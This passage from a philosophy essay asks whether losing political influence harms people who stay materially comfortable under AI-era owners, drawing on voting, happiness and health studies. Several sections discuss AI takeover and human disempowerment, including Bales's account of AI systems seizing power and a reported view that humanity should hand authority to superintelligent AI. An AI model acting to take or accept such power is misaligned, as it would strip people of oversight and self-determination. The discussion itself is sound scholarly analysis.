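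The second remedy implies that if AI systems governed and no human had more influence than any other, nobody would be inferior to another person. Kolodny's complaint would then apply only if the AI systems counted as superiors. Pettit's complaint would remain, since people would still have a master. A relational egalitarian might therefore object much more to rule by a few owners than to a future in which all humans were equally powerless.

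*Democracy and Social Equality* argues against the whole approach, using a series of cases to show that unequal power leads to unequal standing only in some circumstances. A judge, for example, has much more power than a baker, but they can be friends and treat each other as equals. This is a fair objection to the claim that any difference in power makes people unequal, but it is less reassuring about AI owners, because a judge has limited powers and other courts can overturn her decisions.

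### One vote among millions

One reply is that ordinary voters have almost no influence to lose. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012) that an average American's vote had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Losing that chance could hardly make the retiree much worse off.

But small shares of power can protect people when many of them have one. Suppose 900,000 voters each choose between two parties by tossing a coin. The winner's lead will usually be under 2,000 votes, and one extra vote will matter only in a tie, which happens in about 1 in 1,200 such elections. If 100,000 pensioners also vote, a party that wins them by 60% to 40% gains a lead of 20,000 and almost certainly wins the election. Real voters don't toss coins, but parties in a close race still have good reason to keep pensioners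 happy.

The retiree benefits from this even if she never votes. If she alone lost the vote, nothing would change for her, but if all pensioners lost it, parties could ignore them. The gains in Brazil and the American South likewise came from changes that affected whole groups. This answers the objection as long as people need protection, but it does not show that influence is good for someone whose income is already secure.

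Pettit and Kolodny can give a different answer, because neither thinks each person needs a large share of influence. Pettit wants people who dislike a law to be able to put it down to tough luck, rather than to a ruler who is hostile or indifferent to them. This requires people to share control over the government equally, through courts, the press and protest as well as elections. Kolodny mainly wants nobody to have more influence than anyone else. In a country of ten million equal voters, each has one ten-millionth of the influence and nobody is inferior. If a few owners took over, the retiree would lose only a tiny share of influence, but the owners would gain almost all of it.

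Today's democracies don't meet this standard, since rich donors already have more influence than other people. If people lost democracy, they would therefore lose less equality than the ideal suggests, though still a lot.

### Is disempowerment bad as such?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly leaves this question open, but he separates three things that people often treat as one. He writes about AI systems that take power, while the last column applies his categories to the retiree, whose rulers are human.

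| Form of disempowerment | What it means | Does it apply to the retiree? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Someone has illegitimate power over a person | Yes, unless something limits the owners' power |
| Incapacitation | People can no longer build good lives for themselves | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops | No, because some humans still decide |

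Incapacitation is bad on any plausible theory of welfare, and it probably explains much of the fear of losing power, but the retiree is not incapacitated. Her loss of influence resembles disenfranchisement. Bales, however, uses that word for a loss of influence by humanity as a whole, and humanity would keep its influence even under a human dictator.

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He also notes that a cruel dictator losing control is very different from a democracy losing it. Disempowerment therefore doesn't seem bad in every case. How bad it is depends on who loses power, who gains it and whether those affected agreed.

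### Are people happier when they have more say?

Switzerland is a good test case because its people are well off. Its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws or force a referendum. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6 on these rights and compared the scores with a survey of more than 6,000 residents. For each additional point, the share of people who rated their satisfaction with life 10 out of 10 was just under 3 percentage points higher.

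Direct democracy might make people happier because it leads to better policies or because they like taking part. To separate these explanations, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreigners, who live under the same cantonal laws but mostly can't vote. Foreigners were also happier in cantons with more direct democracy, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. Frey and Stutzer attributed the difference to "procedural utility", the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result.

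The comparison is clever, but foreigners may also be treated worse under direct democracy. In many Swiss municipalities, citizens used to vote on whether individual immigrants could become Swiss. Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), found that naturalization rates rose by about 60% after court rulings transferred these decisions to elected councils. So foreigners may have gained less happiness from direct democracy because their neighbors used it against them, not because they were denied the pleasure of voting.

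Later studies also cast doubt on the main result. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer survey data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after allowing for cultural differences such as language. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have less direct democracy, so the original study may partly have measured the effect of culture. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012) found that people in cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied with how democracy works, but not reliably happier.

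An experiment gives better evidence that people value the process. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local projects, such as roads and wells, either by direct vote or at a meeting of representatives. The direct votes changed the choice of projects fairly little, but they made villagers much more satisfied with them. So people seem to like having a say, although being satisfied with a village project is very different from having a better life.

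None of these studies includes people without any political power. The Swiss results compare citizens who have an unusual amount of influence with citizens who have somewhat less, so a weak effect there doesn't rule out a large one for people who lose all political power.

### Control at work and richer neighbors

Studies of work suggest that a lack of control can damage the health of people who aren't poor. The Whitehall II study has followed 10,308 British civil servants since the 1980s. In *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (1997), Bosma and colleagues found that those with little control over their work had about twice the odds of reporting new heart disease over the next few years. Low control also accounted for more of the difference in heart disease between junior and senior staff than smoking and other standard risks did.

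The effect now looks smaller. Kivimäki and colleagues combined 13 European studies of nearly 200,000 people in *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (2012) and found that those with demanding jobs and little control had a 23% higher risk of the disease. Illness can also hold back a career. Anne Case and Christina Paxson reanalyzed the Whitehall data in *The Long Reach of Childhood Health and Circumstance* (2011) and found that health predicted later promotion, but they found little sign that a civil servant's grade affected later health.

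Whitehall is also weak evidence about political power, because it measured control over daily tasks. Someone can vote in every election and still have a boss who times her breaks. The retiree has no boss and can spend her days as she likes. If automation freed people from jobs they had little control over, it could give them more control over their daily tasks even as they lost political influence.

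Other people's wealth may also affect happiness. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer matched the reported happiness of thousands of Americans to average earnings in their area. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbors earned more. A rise in neighbors' earnings reduced happiness by about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. The effect was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbors.

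If this pattern held in a much richer world, someone whose income grew tenfold while their neighbors' grew a hundredfold would feel worse than before. Such changes are far outside the range of Luttmer's data, and AI billionaires would mostly not be other people's neighbors. The finding also concerns income, so it gives people a reason to dislike falling behind economically, but it would apply equally if they had full political rights.

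People who refuse a technology together may avoid this comparison. In *Beyond Money* (2004), Diener and Seligman collected surveys in which groups rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Amish people in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as a group of the richest Americans, while Amish people in Illinois averaged 4.9. The samples were small, but they suggest that people can live happily beside richer and more technologically advanced neighbors. But the Amish have a strong community and control over its rules, so they are not powerless.

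### Could non-adopters lose their standing?

A society that sincerely believes people who don't use AI can't manage their own lives might take away their rights. Daniel Wikler described a similar danger in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), which imagines that many people have used technology to become much more intelligent. Today, the law lets most adults make foolish decisions but allows guardians to decide for people with severe cognitive impairments, usually on the grounds that they can't handle the ordinary demands of life. But those demands depend on how a society works. If enhanced people made contracts, taxes and medical choices far more complicated, someone whose intelligence is normal today might no longer cope, and the same justification would support giving them a guardian.

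AI could have this effect without changing anyone's brain. If everyone else used AI to negotiate leases and insurance policies thousands of pages long, a person who refused to use it could easily sign a ruinous contract. Officials might then restrict which contracts non-adopters could sign, and later question whether people who can't understand the law should vote on it.

One reply is that rights require only enough ability, not equal ability. A professor and someone who left school at 14 each get one vote because both can understand what they are choosing. This is a good reason not to raise the standard whenever some people get smarter, but it is a weaker reply if the choices become too complicated for an unaided person to understand. A society could then give non-adopters a human or AI adviser, much as courts provide lawyers, though some non-adopters would object to relying on AI even indirectly.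 Past tests of ability, such as the literacy tests for voters in the American South, also give reason to distrust new ones.

In *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996), Allen Buchanan argues that a society partly decides whom to exclude when it chooses how people will work together. Someone who can't read is at a severe disadvantage in an economy that depends on written documents, but not in one where nobody reads. Buchanan compares this to choosing a card game for a group that includes small children. Bridge would leave the children out, while a simple game would let everyone play but bore the adults. He thinks the children have a legitimate interest in being included, and the adults have one in playing the more rewarding game.

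A very rich society could afford to keep paper forms, human clerks and short contracts for those who want them, but it might not do so if non-adopters had no influence over the choice. In 2022 a retired Spanish doctor, Carlos San Juan, gathered more than 600,000 signatures for "I'm old, not an idiot", a petition against banks forcing customers to use apps and cash machines. Spanish banks then agreed to longer counter hours and more help for older people. The banks had an economic reason to keep these customers, and politicians had a reason to want their votes. The retiree might have neither form of influence, so she could be unable to see a doctor or rent a home without AI even while her income stayed high.

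### A say over the future

Losing influence can also matter to people for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Suppose the retiree wants a forest near her home to survive long after her death, and the owners clear it a century later. This frustrates her desire, but it's not obvious that her life went any worse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit similarly imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping she recovers and never hearing of her again. If she later recovers, that hardly makes his own life go better. Many desire theorists therefore hold that only desires about a person's own life count toward their welfare. The retiree could reject premise 5 and still have a strong reason to want a vote.

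*Human empowerment in an AI society* likewise distinguishes individuals losing control of their lives from human values losing influence over the future. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines a generous welfare state in which people live comfortably on handouts but have no political voice. She thinks this future would be much less good than one with proper representation and careful public debate. Her claim is about the future as a whole, and it could be true even if everyone in that welfare state were content.

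Bales discusses a more extreme case, in which people flourish on Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilization. Some would say that these people have lost nothing important. Bales thinks it matters whether the AI civilization is morally good, and whether people are morally required to put vast resources to good use wherever they can. He also separates the decision to build such AI from how people should judge it afterwards. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, but that would not make it wise to create them.

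Who holds power would matter much less if all powerful people eventually came to want the same good things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions that a surprising number of early readers believed this would happen. If they were right, even a global dictator advised by superintelligent AI would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. Forethought doubts it, because people today agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, a life designed for the most pleasure may look very different from one designed to satisfy people's preferences. Forethought compares people's values to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 meters, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

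Past moral progress also depended partly on wronged groups protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens in factory farms can't do this, and someone could design digital minds that never complain. Powerless humans could still speak up, but rulers who didn't need them could ignore what they said.

For these reasons, some people want those in power to have varied moral views. Suppose one person in 10,000 has an important moral insight that everyone else lacks. If 25 people chosen at random ruled the world, the chance that at least one of them had it would be 0.25%. With 10,000 rulers the chance would be 63%, and with 100,000 it would be over 99.9%. Real rulers would be more alike than a random sample, especially if they came from the same few companies. More diversity isn't always better, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to destroy what the others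 value.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether humans should keep control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes little sense for a person to drive once the machine is safer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both spoke out against the idea.

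Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a drug, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Axios published Mills's report and stood by it.

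The comparison with cars is convincing where people agree on the goal, since nearly all passengers want to arrive safely. It is much less convincing for government, because people disagree about what a government should aim for. Amodei recognizes this when he appeals to self-determination, and his appeal implies that good results would not be enough to justify rule by AI. But keeping humans in charge would not by itself give the retiree a say, because those humans could be the same few owners who pay her income.
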